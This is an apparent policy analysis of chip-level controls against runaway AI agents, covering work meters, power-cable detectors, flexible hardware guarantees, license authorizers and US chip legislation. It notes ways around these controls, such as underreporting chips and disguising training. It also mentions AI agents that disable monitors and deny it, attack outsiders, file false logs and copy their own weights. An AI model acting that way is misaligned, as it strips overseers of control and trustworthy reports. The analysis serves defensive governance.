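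Chips could also report how much work they have done. A meter on each chip would count operations or clock cycles, and the chip would sign the total. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each chip did 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice, 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

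A developer could appear to stay below it by submitting reports from only 60,000 of the chips. The reported total would be 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and every signature would be genuine. An auditor would therefore need a complete list of the chips in the cluster, which is another reason to verify how chips are connected. Developers could also split the work among several data centers or add irrelevant calculations to disguise the training.

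These mechanisms apply mainly to training new systems. They could slow AI systems that were training their own successors, or at least alert people that this was happening. They would do little against an agent that already had a trained model, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### A sensor on the power cable

Most chips in use today have no meter that an outsider could trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) therefore explores whether a verifier could give a chip demanding tasks and infer from its timing and memory use whether it is also doing other work. Other researchers measure the chip's electricity use from outside.

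Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current in a chip's supply cable with a Rogowski coil, a loop placed around the cable. He recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (the computing a model does when serving users). He fitted a detector only to the permitted activities, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. Such a detector is useful because an inspector cannot collect examples of every trick a cheating operator might invent.

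The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short recordings of training, including when the training was disguised by any of five methods. When an operator alternated secret training with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It was less reliable when the recordings of permitted work were incomplete or corrupt, and an operator might have a chance to corrupt them.

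False alarms could be a problem at scale. The detector raised one during 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. A single alarm is too little evidence for a firm estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 1.6 hours to one every 350 hours or so. An auditor could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms together, as they would during a large training run.

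A second project, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), assembled 930 ordinary and 680 deliberately misleading power recordings from an Nvidia H200. The recordings cover 17 AI models and 25 kinds of other work, so researchers can now test detectors on a wider range of activity.

Sensors like these could reveal an undeclared training run within seconds, far faster than people noticed any of the 2026 incidents. But an agent that has escaped control is using a finished model, so its work is inference, which Kimpson's detector would treat as permitted.

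### Rules that can change after the chip is built

A government that chose one of these mechanisms now might find in five years that it had measured the wrong thing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are intended to avoid this. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) requires that there be no practical way to bypass the check and still use the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

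In the design that Petrie and colleagues published in 2025, a small guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else. All data and instructions pass through it, so it can inspect them, sign reports about them, and encrypt or block them. It would not need to rely on the AI chip to report its work correctly. Chips could also combine their reports, so that a developer could prove that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number or how the model works.

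The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules, and the processor accepts new ones only if enough of the designated parties sign them. A chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. This resembles a license, except that each renewal could bring new rules.

A protective enclosure surrounds both processors. If the only aim is to verify past work, the enclosure just has to reveal tampering, because inspectors can punish a cheat they discover. For a promise about future work, the device would also have to disable itself if tampered with, since the owner might openly break the enclosure once the promise became inconvenient. The 2024 memo suggests nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot, with a circuit that ignites it if the power fails. A dead battery could then destroy a lawful customer's chip. The 2025 design is less destructive, erasing the secret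 keys and optionally blowing tiny fuses.

The two requirements are in tension. A device that accepts new rules can accept bad ones, so anyone who gained control of enough signing keys could remove the check without touching the hardware. Rival states might also fear that the design contained a hidden weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and that the device would lock if their outputs differed. According to the paper, this might raise the added cost from 5 percent to 10.

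Time is the more immediate problem. The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* set a goal of large-scale use by 2027. That paper estimates that if manufacturers built the hardware into their chips, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace older ones at the frontier of AI. If that work began in December 2026, the new chips would displace the older ones between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitting existing machines, perhaps by replacing the component that connects them to the network, would be faster, but the guarantee processor would be easier to separate from the chip.

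### What exists and what is still a design

| Mechanism | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attestation of a single chip | Commercial product |
| Attestation across a large training run | Needs further development |
| Location by signal delay | Commercial product, not secure against a well-equipped smuggler |
| Identifying a chip by its hardware fingerprint | Small proof of concept |
| Detecting training from a chip's current | Experimental result |
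| Fixed sets and adjustable caps | Designs |
| Signed totals for a training run | Some components exist, but the full system is a design |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Design that draws on existing components |

The products on this list check a chip's identity, firmware and approximate location. Restrictions on what a chip may do still mostly exist only as designs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that full governance through the chip is not yet available on most hardware, but argues that existing security features already provide some of its functions.

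### Turning safety rules into measurements

To reduce the risk of losing control, a government might require developers to disclose large training runs, test models before serving them, and supervise their agents. Chips could help enforce the disclosure rule fairly directly, because they can count operations. The main difficulty would be finding chips that don't report their counts. Petrie and colleagues suggest that if the danger became acute, states could use the same counts to assure one another that nobody was training a model beyond an agreed size. People could learn from a count that a more capable model may be coming, but not whether they will be able to control it.

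Hashes could also be used to enforce a testing rule. Testers would sign a certificate containing the hash of the approved weights, and the guarantee processor would serve only weights whose hash matched a certificate. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the company in Colgan and colleagues' scenario would have needed a new certificate before it could run its cyber agent. The tests could run inside the device, which would keep the weights hidden from the testers and the test questions hidden from the developer.

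The chip could confirm that a model had passed a test, but not that the test was good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations, so its certificate would have been accurate but misleading. Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that work even when someone has trained the model to do badly on them is a very difficult open problem. The hash also doesn't cover the instructions, tools and accounts that turn a model into an agent.

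Supervision is the hardest of the three to check. "Adequate supervision" is a judgment, and a chip can only check substitutes for it:

- **A monitoring program is running.** Attestation can cover this if the program is part of the measured software. It could have exposed the OpenAI agent that removed a program's monitor in October and then denied it. It would not show whether the monitor recognizes dangerous behavior.
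- **A person has approved the work.** The chip could require a signature from a supervisor's key every hour. It could not tell whether the supervisor had read anything, or whether the company had written a script to sign automatically.
- **Someone has received the alerts.** The chip could require confirmation of each one. OpenAI's staff could have confirmed their alert in June and still let the agents continue.

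Such checks would help a company that wanted to supervise its agents well, because an agent could not quietly switch them off. But a company could satisfy all three with very little supervision if it only wanted to comply.

OpenAI's chips could have passed most of the checks in this section during the Hugging Face attack, because they were genuine, in the right place, and running models that OpenAI had chosen to test. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a device used to search for software flaws cannot detect whether the person means to repair them or exploit them. Breaking into Hugging Face likewise involved much the same kind of computation as breaking into the practice targets OpenAI had assigned.

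A rule about where the weights may go avoids most of these judgments. Petrie and colleagues describe devices that encrypt a model's weights before sending them out and let only certain other devices decrypt them. An agent that copied the encrypted weights to a rented server could not run them there. To keep operating, it would need access to another developer's model, and that developer could cut off its access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that current hardware can protect weights, and describes a system called TALOS that ties each running program to a single identity so that nobody can clone it.

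This is probably a guarantee processor's most useful defense against loss of control, because it would keep an agent from getting an independent copy of its own model. But according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, extracting a finished model might take only one compromised chip, while training a forbidden model would take many. Confinement would not stop an agent from attacking outsiders over the network while its model stayed on approved chips, as OpenAI's agents did. It also has to be in place before the weights get out, since encrypting the developer's copy has no effect on copies already downloaded.

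## Which systems chip controls would reach

A chip control can stop an agent only where its model runs. If the billing agent paid for access to a model in a distant data center, closing its account would be easier than refusing licenses to the data center. Chip controls become more useful when the developer can't or won't cut the agent off, or when the agent has its own copy of the weights. Their effect then depends mostly on whose chips the agent is using.

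| Where the model runs | What refusing a license would achieve | What attestation would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own data center | Stops the system even if the developer refuses to act or has lost control of its servers | Could show that required monitoring software was missing |
| Rented machines | Stops the system if officials know which customer's chips to refuse | Could show that the weights had no certificate |
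| Many machines, through stolen access | Stops each copy officials find, along with the victim's own work on those chips | Could help owners notice software they did not install |
| Older, consumer or foreign chips without controls | Nothing | Little, though some older chips can report their firmware |

The Hugging Face attack belongs in the first row. A license would have mattered there only if OpenAI had refused to shut down its own computers or the agents had locked its staff out. An outside authorizer would also have needed to learn about the problem, probably from OpenAI.

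Refusing licenses to a large developer could disrupt services that many people use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly half of it to serve around a billion users. An authorizer that could only refuse the whole company would have to cut off all those users to stop one test. Avoiding this would require a separate license for each small group of chips, and the authorizer would need to know what each group was doing.

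In the third row, the chips belong to honest owners, so their licenses would keep renewing. Suppose a system has broken into 100 companies and runs one copy of its model at each. If officials have a 95 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding all 100 is only 0.6 percent. A license also adds little once officials have found a copy, because the owner wants the intruder gone and would usually switch the machine off when told.

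### An agent on licensed chips

The hardest case for chip controls is an agent on properly licensed chips that nobody suspects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes refusing to renew licenses for chips that fall into malicious hands, provided this "becomes known". The same condition applies to a runaway agent. Roughly,

chance of stopping the agent = chance that someone notices in time × chance that the authorizer then refuses × chance that the chips then halt

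If these chances are 50, 80 and 99 percent, the control works about 40 percent of the time. A perfect lock on the chip would barely change that, but raising the chance of detection to 75 percent would increase it to 59 percent. The numbers are illustrative, though 50 percent is not pessimistic for detection, since Anthropic's monitoring missed half of its simulated attacks in every trial.

The authorizer's decision could fail too. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why officials might have to cut the power: the developer is unwilling to act, it is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Licensing would bypass a developer that was unwilling or unable to act. But an agent could also compromise the authorizer, and the authorizer's staff could disagree about whether control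 had been lost.

The agent might not need to attack the authorizer. If the company in Colgan and colleagues' scenario passed on the cyber agent's false logs in good faith, the authorizer would see no reason to refuse a renewal. Requiring several parties to sign each license would not help if they all relied on the same logs. They would need evidence from sources the agent could not reach, such as complaints from the hospitals and utilities it had broken into, or a sensor on the chips' power cables. The chip's own reports may also be unreliable, since research described in October found that attackers could exploit weaknesses in the hardware that runs major AI models to make chatbots give dangerous answers (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*).

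Some controls would work before anyone noticed a problem. *International Security Applications* distinguishes discretionary enforcement, in which someone chooses whose chips to restrict, from fixed rules that apply equally to every user, such as a requirement to run only approved models. Another fixed rule would require every company to devote a set amount of computing to supervising each model it deploys, which would make companies less tempted to save money on monitoring to keep up with competitors.

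Fixed rules would help most against an agent that was running an unapproved model or had switched off its monitor. If an approved model misbehaved under a working monitor, the control would still depend on detecting the misbehavior.

### Eight chips or 10,000

The controls also have to work at the right scale. Consider a model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, each stored in one byte. The weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs

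1,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.1

or at least eight chips, which is the number in a standard server.

Eight chips are a bare minimum. Together they have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 128 for everything besides the weights, including the working memory the model uses to keep track of each conversation. Long conversations put particular strain on this memory, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry. However, engineers can often store each parameter in half a byte with some loss of accuracy, and the weights would then fit on four chips.

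Petrie designed his off-switch to prevent unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips. That many chips could hold 1,250 copies of a trillion-parameter model, so a project could stay below the scale he was most concerned about and still run a large number of uncontrolled agents. The 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face would have fitted on 5,600 chips even if each had needed its own copy of the model. In practice they would need far fewer, because one set of weights can serve many agents at once.

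A license could still work on eight chips. Each chip would have its own lock, and an agent without laboratory equipment could not break the locks on either eight chips or 10,000. The number of chips matters if the agent has human help. If each chip had 10,000 security blocks, a team would have to deal with 80,000 blocks to unlock eight chips and 100 million to unlock 10,000 chips. Petrie's defense is therefore much weaker against someone who needs only one server.

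A system would need far more hardware to run many fast copies of itself. Agents that share a set of weights split the chips' processing capacity, and each needs its own working memory. Suppose an eight-chip server could run ten agents at an acceptable speed. Ten thousand agents would then need 8,000 chips. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, running all the agents ten times faster would take 80,000.

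Training a successor would be even harder. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and newer runs may well be larger. At an H100's practical speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the time needed depends on the number of chips as follows.

| Chips | Time to repeat the training run |
|---|---|
| 8 | About 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | About 4 years |
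| 100,000 | About 145 days |

An agent on a single server could not train a successor like this. It might still be able to modify itself, since fine-tuning takes far less computing than training from scratch. Fine-tuning with one ten-thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4 would take eight chips about six months, if they had enough memory.

These figures support the proponents' strongest reply, that even partial coverage limits an uncontrolled system's speed and scale. If most large clusters had controls, a system on the remaining chips would have trouble running thousands of fast copies and could hardly train a more capable model, so partial coverage is a good defense against runaway AI research. It is a poor defense against a single damaging attack, because the system could still break into a company with little computing, as the Zero Energy test showed.

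### How long coverage would take

Petrie's security blocks would have to go into new chips. If serious work began now and took the 18 months to four years that CNAS estimated, it would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips, the generation after Rubin, to start shipping in 2028, so their design is probably too far along to add thousands of new circuits. If governments require full controls soon, the start of 2030 is a reasonable guess for the first chips that have them.

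Chip controls would need to cover several companies. Nvidia supplies a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of two million H100s. A rule that applied only to Nvidia would miss those chips. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, whoever designs them, so a requirement enforced at its factories could cover most of the market.

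Chips already in use would not have the controls. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists these chips as one of the main obstacles to hardware controls, because they become harder to replace or retrofit as companies make more of them.

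Fast growth also reduces the old chips' share of the total. If every new chip had controls from the start of 2030, and nobody retired an old one, the share of computing power without controls after *t* years would be

1 ÷ *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

where *g* is the factor by which the total stock grows each year. The computing power sold each quarter has recently been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at that rate, the top row of the table would apply. The other rows assume slower growth.

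| Yearly growth of the stock | Without controls at the end of 2030 | End of 2031 | End of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 1.2-fold | 83% | 69% | 48% |

Growth in computing power will probably slow, because spending on AI chips and data centers, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year, could not keep rising by 70 percent a year for long without an enormous economic boom. If computing power grows between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold a year, controls would cover 80 percent of it sometime between the fall of 2031 and the end of 2033. This is within the range that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives for different hardware. A firmware license could cover some existing chips much sooner.

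Retiring old chips would speed this up, especially if growth were slow. Nvidia defends an estimate that AI chips last four to six years, while some investors and analysts think two or three years is realistic, according to SpaceDaily. If Nvidia's estimate is right, owners would retire the last chips without controls between the end of 2033 and the end of 2035.

The proponents' second reply is that the chips are becoming less important, and the sales figures support this. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, sales have grown so quickly that chips from the last two years would make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out. Old chips also lose nearly all their remaining value once their electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for their work, according to *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) from CITP, Princeton University's technology policy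 center.

But an old chip that is worthless to a cloud company can still run an agent. Somebody who wanted to release an agent could buy old chips cheaply, and an agent that used stolen access to chips would not pay for the electricity. Most old chips could also run for years if their owners kept using them. SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found a failure rate of 9 percent a year, and at that rate 62 percent of chips would still work after five years.

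Even a small share of a very large stock is a lot of chips. Suppose the stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and only 1.5-fold in each of the next three years. At the start of 2030, the world would have computing power equal to about 170 million H100s without full controls. One ten-thousandth of that, as H200s, would be enough to run about 2,100 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The percentage in the table is the right measure for concerns about large training runs, but the number of chips left over matters more for concerns about a single agent. That number would remain large until owners scrapped the chips.

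### Chinese chips

Controls required by American law would not automatically apply to chips that Chinese companies design and make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output is equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is less than 4 percent as large. Huawei has trouble getting enough fast memory, and if it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

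For now, Chinese chips are a small but not negligible gap in coverage for large-scale training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. In theory, the data center could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about six months. It would probably take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature and more of the chips' computing power is wasted.

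The gap is much larger for finished models, because fitting one on a set of chips depends more on memory than speed. About 1.18 million of Huawei's 2026 chips have 128 gigabytes of memory each. Nine of these chips could hold the trillion-parameter model with some room to spare, so all of them together could hold about 131,000 copies. Many copies would run slowly, because the most common of these chips has much less memory bandwidth than an H100, but an agent with days to work may not need to be fast.

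Chinese companies also use chips that American controls could reach. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally allow them to rent chips in other countries, and if the host's chips had a license, it would apply there. It would also apply to controlled chips smuggled into China, but not to chips smuggled in before the controls existed. Full coverage would require China to put controls in its own chips, and designing better controls cannot make that happen.

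### When models need fewer chips

An agent may soon need fewer than eight chips, because smaller models are becoming more capable. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters, achieves results comparable to those of Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger, on several benchmarks. At one byte per parameter, the smaller model takes up 32 gigabytes and fits on a single H200. At half a byte, it would fit on a good gaming card. Similar benchmark scores don't show that it could carry out a long cyberattack as well as the larger model.

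If the number of chips needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that needs eight chips today would need one by the end of 2029. Full chip controls might reach the market just as a single old chip without those controls became enough to provide the abilities that worry governments today.

*International Security Applications* replies that better methods also help whoever has the most computing power. Companies with large licensed clusters would use the same advances to build still stronger models, which they could use for defense. A government would therefore need to keep control of only the most capable systems at any given time, rather than prevent everyone from ever reaching a fixed level of ability.

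This is a good reply if danger depends on being ahead of the defenders, but it is less convincing where a fixed level of ability is enough to do harm. A better model elsewhere does not make a small water company with outdated software safer unless somebody uses that model to fix the company's systems.

The same difficulty applies to consumer chips. *International Security Applications* would probably exempt them. It argues that companies could hardly buy enough gaming cards for a large cluster unnoticed, and that training very powerful models across many home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible. It acknowledges that people could still use small numbers of cards to run or fine-tune models, but says they would probably have trouble obtaining the weights of powerful ones. This is not true of open-weight models. If small amounts of computing turned out to be dangerous, recalling consumer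 cards would be impractical, and governments would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies with their own AI tools.

### A register of uncontrolled chips

The proponents' remaining reply is that governments could track chips they cannot lock. *International Security Applications* proposes a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by random inspections. Owners would return some chips for retrofitting. The registration threshold could be low, because keeping a list is cheap and makes it easier to add stricter rules later.

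Even with many chips to count, a census would be easier because ownership is concentrated. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The rest would be harder to count, and governments could hide their own data centers. A census that missed just 0.1 percent of the stock at that time would have missed the equivalent of 20,000 H100s.

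Inspections have the same bias toward large projects as Petrie's lock. Suppose inspectors examine one registered chip in every 1,000, chosen at random. If someone has diverted 10,000 of the chips to a secret project, the chance that inspectors pick at least one of them is

1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>

or more than 99.99 percent. For eight chips, it is 0.8 percent.

The register would be more useful once an agent had attracted attention. If investigators traced an attack to a data center, they could look up how many uncontrolled chips it held and who owned them. They could then ask the owner to check those machines, or go to court if the owner refused. The owner would still have to switch the machines off by hand.

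## Who would control the controls

A licensing system that could stop an escaped agent could also shut down computing for a hospital, a rival company or another country's research. Whoever holds the keys decides whether to grant or refuse a license, and the chip can check only that the signature is valid, not whether there was a good reason for the decision.

### Choosing an authorizer

The chipmaker would be the easiest choice, because it already puts secret keys into its chips and signs their firmware. It can also impose conditions without waiting for a law, as Nvidia did in November with its location checks for foreign cloud companies. But even those checks support government audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The audits are done by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

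A national regulator would have clearer legal authority, but someone would have to decide which country's regulator issues the licenses. Suppose the billing company is German and rents American chips in a Norwegian data center. If Norway issues the licenses, the United States needs Norway's help to stop an agent there from attacking American hospitals. The Norwegian data center can run only as long as the United States allows if the licenses are American. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes licenses from the government where the owner will use the chip, and acknowledges that this would give that government substantially more power over individual users.

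Several states could instead hold keys that they must combine to use the controls. This would make it harder for one government to abuse them, but it would also give the states more ways to disagree.

| Authorizer | Possible mistake | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | A faulty update stops customers around the world | It keeps a valuable customer running despite a warning |
| National regulator | Officials act on a false alarm or refuse the wrong customer | The government cuts off critics at home or puts pressure on another country |
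| Several states | They argue while an agent spreads, or one of them loses its key | One state withholds its signature to win an unrelated dispute |

### A key shared among five states

Cryptographers can split a signing key into five shares so that any three produce a valid signature and any two are useless. They can also require all five. Suppose five states hold one share each. Each state has a 10 percent chance of approving a license it should refuse, perhaps for a secret weapons project. It also has a 10 percent chance of failing to approve one for a lawful user, whether through spite, error or a broken connection. If the states act independently and a license needs three signatures, the chance that the weapons project gets one is

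10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent. The table compares this with requiring one signature or all five.

| Signatures required | Chance of licensing a dangerous user | Chance of cutting off a lawful user |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five signatures nearly eliminates wrongful approvals, but it also lets any one state stop any chip by doing nothing. In general, if a license needs *m* signatures out of *n*, stopping a chip takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals, so requiring more signatures lowers the number of refusals needed.

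*International Security Applications* suggests the other extreme, in which a license from any one of a set of major states would be enough. No state could then cut off another's chips unless all the others agreed. This protects well against abuse but poorly against a runaway agent, because stopping the agent's chips would also require every state to refuse a license. If there were five states and each independently had a 90 percent chance of refusing in a real emergency, all five would refuse only 59 percent of the time, while at least three would refuse 99 percent of the time.

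States are unlikely to act independently, which matters more than the exact percentages. If three of the five are close allies, a three-signature rule lets them approve or refuse any license together, leaving the other two with no say. A five-signature rule would give those two a veto, but it would also give one to each of the allies.

A designer could have chips accept two kinds of license, one that lasts a week and needs all five states' signatures and one that lasts a day and needs only three. A single state could then move a customer it suspects to daily renewals by refusing to sign the weekly license. This would make a later stop much faster, but three states would still have to refuse before the customer's chips stopped.

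Changes to the chips' rules need separate treatment because a bad rule could affect everyone at once. *International Security Applications* proposes that chips accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, sign. Requiring unanimity is also risky here, because a state that secretly found a way around the locks could use it and then refuse to sign the repair, leaving every other state bound by rules it had escaped. Repairs could require fewer signatures than new restrictions, but then the states would have to agree on what counts as a repair.

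Another safeguard would limit what any authorizer could take away. Chips might always be allowed to run in small clusters with slow outside connections, and to run certain models that authorities had once approved as safe. A hospital could then keep its AI system whatever foreign governments did. But an escaped agent might be protected too, since it could need only eight chips or be running an approved model. The guarantee is useful to users because authorizers can't withdraw it, so they couldn't withdraw it to stop the agent either.

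### Where American law stands

In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring checks on exported AI chips. The requirement comes from the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The original bill called for location verification within 180 days. It also called for a later study of stronger features, such as throttling, which officials could have made mandatory within two years. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this version.

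The bill has since become more flexible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on March 26 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip illegally. The mechanism does not have to be inside the chip. Inspections or signals that verify a chip's location could be enough. The House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also let companies headquartered in the United States certify that they still controlled their chips.

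*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide the evidence. The criticism is fair, but the text doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from inspecting at random. The department could also act well before the one-year deadline, as Rehman urges.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would lead to about $12 million in discretionary spending through 2031. That might pay for a modest enforcement program, but it would hardly pay for an authority that issued licenses to millions of chips around the clock.

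In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported a plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to the Senate's annual defense bill. Representative Bill Huizenga's amendment to the House bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have the government first assess possible security mechanisms in consultation with the public. The final House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. It includes all three measures, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

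- **The Chip Security Act** would require businesses to track chips in order to combat smuggling.
- **The AI Overwatch Act** would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. It would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- **The MATCH Act** would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

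The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). This provision comes closer than location checks to controlling how people use chips, but the license would be a legal permit to rent computing power, and the chip itself would not check it.

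The House could vote within days of the bill's release. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law in some form (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Senate has separately passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). These rewards need no change to the hardware.

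None of these measures would put an off-switch in a chip. CSIS notes that the draft it examined avoids language suggesting a mandatory kill switch and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. But under an earlier text published by the House Select Committee on China, the Commerce Department would study further mechanisms to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use and develop requirements for any it chose. These could include usage licenses, which prevent use, and throttles, which hinder it, so critics who regard tracking as a first step toward remote control have some basis for concern.

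Governments have mostly discussed AI kill switches as powers over companies and data centers. The American kill switch bill and the proposal the British government rejected in September both took this form. Neither government has adopted a plan to stop AI systems by refusing licenses to their chips.

### Two scares about remote control

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or allow someone to disable them remotely. Nvidia denied putting in any backdoor. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued the following month that chips should have neither backdoors nor kill switches, because hackers would exploit them.

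The summons is poor evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. It came weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on selling the chip to China, and Beijing had its own reason to discourage customers from depending on it. CSIS describes how China has used earlier American export controls to justify large investments in domestic chip companies. But the episode does show how China might respond to a chip that really had an off-switch, as chips would under a licensing system with an American authorizer.

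The second episode involved no special hardware. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* is a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, based partly on a workshop held five days after the order. It reports that people abroad were mainly concerned that the United States could use a "kill switch" on AI models, even though the dispute had also drawn attention to what the models could do.

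The order strengthened the case for what many governments call AI sovereignty. The term is vague, but the memo suggests that most countries want the ability to make choices about AI that serve their own interests, which is a more modest goal than complete independence. They want reliable access to foreign models and chips, with some domestic capacity in case they lose that access.

A country worried by the Fable order can protect itself by downloading an open-weight model and running it on chips it owns, so that Washington cannot cut it off by giving an order to a developer. A licensing system with an American authorizer would remove that protection, because the country would need Washington's permission to use its chips. Chip licenses would therefore threaten importing states more than the Fable order does.

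Anthropic had to carry out the order, and it could have asked a court to block it. If officials refused to renew the license for a customer's chips, no company would have to act, and the customer would have to win its case after the chips had stopped working. The main advantage of a chip control in an emergency is that it bypasses an uncooperative company, but this also removes someone who might object to an unlawful order.

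### Objections to tracking and licensing

American chipmakers worry more about how foreign buyers will see security features than about their technical cost, according to CSIS. If a chip has a built-in means of enforcement, buyers may regard it as a tool of American policy. CSIS compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they feared the United States could control it through its software. Companies elsewhere, including in France and Israel, could benefit by selling chips that seem more neutral.

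Buyers have few good alternatives for now. Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia, and a new competitor would need years to design a leading chip and find a factory to make it. Sales are therefore more likely to fall gradually than suddenly. But governments could still respond to a tracking requirement by spending more on rival chips, which the United States would not control.

Supporters of location checks think they could increase exports, because officials could approve more sales if they could tell where the chips were. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that without the checks, officials must choose between restricting sales broadly, which drives customers toward Chinese chips, and approving more sales that smugglers can exploit. This is a reasonable argument for tracking, but it does not apply to an off-switch. A buyer may accept a location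 check in exchange for better chips, but will want much stronger assurances before accepting someone else's power to shut the chips off.

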